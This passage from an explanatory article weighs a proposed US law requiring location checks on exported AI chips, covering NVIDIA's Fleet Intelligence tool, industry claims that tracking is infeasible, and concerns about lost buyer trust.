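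A provider that removes the software may find it harder to buy the next generation of GPUs. That threat is unlikely to deter a smuggler, so the rule will help most if it exposes a shell company before the company passes the GPUs on. A new customer that never connects its GPUs would at least attract attention.

NVIDIA had long resisted tighter export controls, and The Standard called the announcement a notable shift. Fleet Intelligence could plausibly count as a location check under the Act, but Commerce would have to decide whether to trust landmarks that NVIDIA itself operates.

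### The dispute over feasibility

Chip companies have questioned whether such checks can work. In July 2025, industry groups including the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, asked Congress for a full review of technical feasibility before it passed a law. In March 2026, the association called the proposed tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

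Foster's account of his private talks with NVIDIA suggests the opposite. He said the company's representatives responded in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to MIT Technology Review, as summarised in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA didn't respond when the magazine asked it to confirm the conversation. Foster wants the bill to pass, and the association represents companies that would have to comply, so both have reasons to present the evidence selectively.

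The two positions are less contradictory than they sound. NVIDIA's tool is good evidence that the company can estimate the location of a GPU whose operator cooperates, and Foster's account now adds little to that evidence. But the tool hasn't been tested against a smuggler who can open the GPU and spend months trying to extract its key, so the association's word "untested" still seems fair for that case.

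The objection that the bill gives chipmakers too little time has become weaker. CSIS objected to the original six-month deadline because major changes to a chip's design usually take two or three years. A location check may need only new firmware, which IAPS thinks could be ready in as little as six months and cost less than $1 million to roll out. Huizenga's text also allows a year and doesn't direct Commerce to require new hardware.

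CSIS itself considers lost trust a bigger concern for chipmakers than the cost of the technology. It points to Spain, Portugal and Switzerland, which reconsidered buying the American F-35 fighter partly because they feared US control through its software. Buyers of AI chips might turn to suppliers that don't report to Washington. The comparison fits a kill switch better than a location check, which gives the US government information but no control over the chip. As with the H20, though, a foreign buyer can't confirm that lack of control when the firmware is closed.
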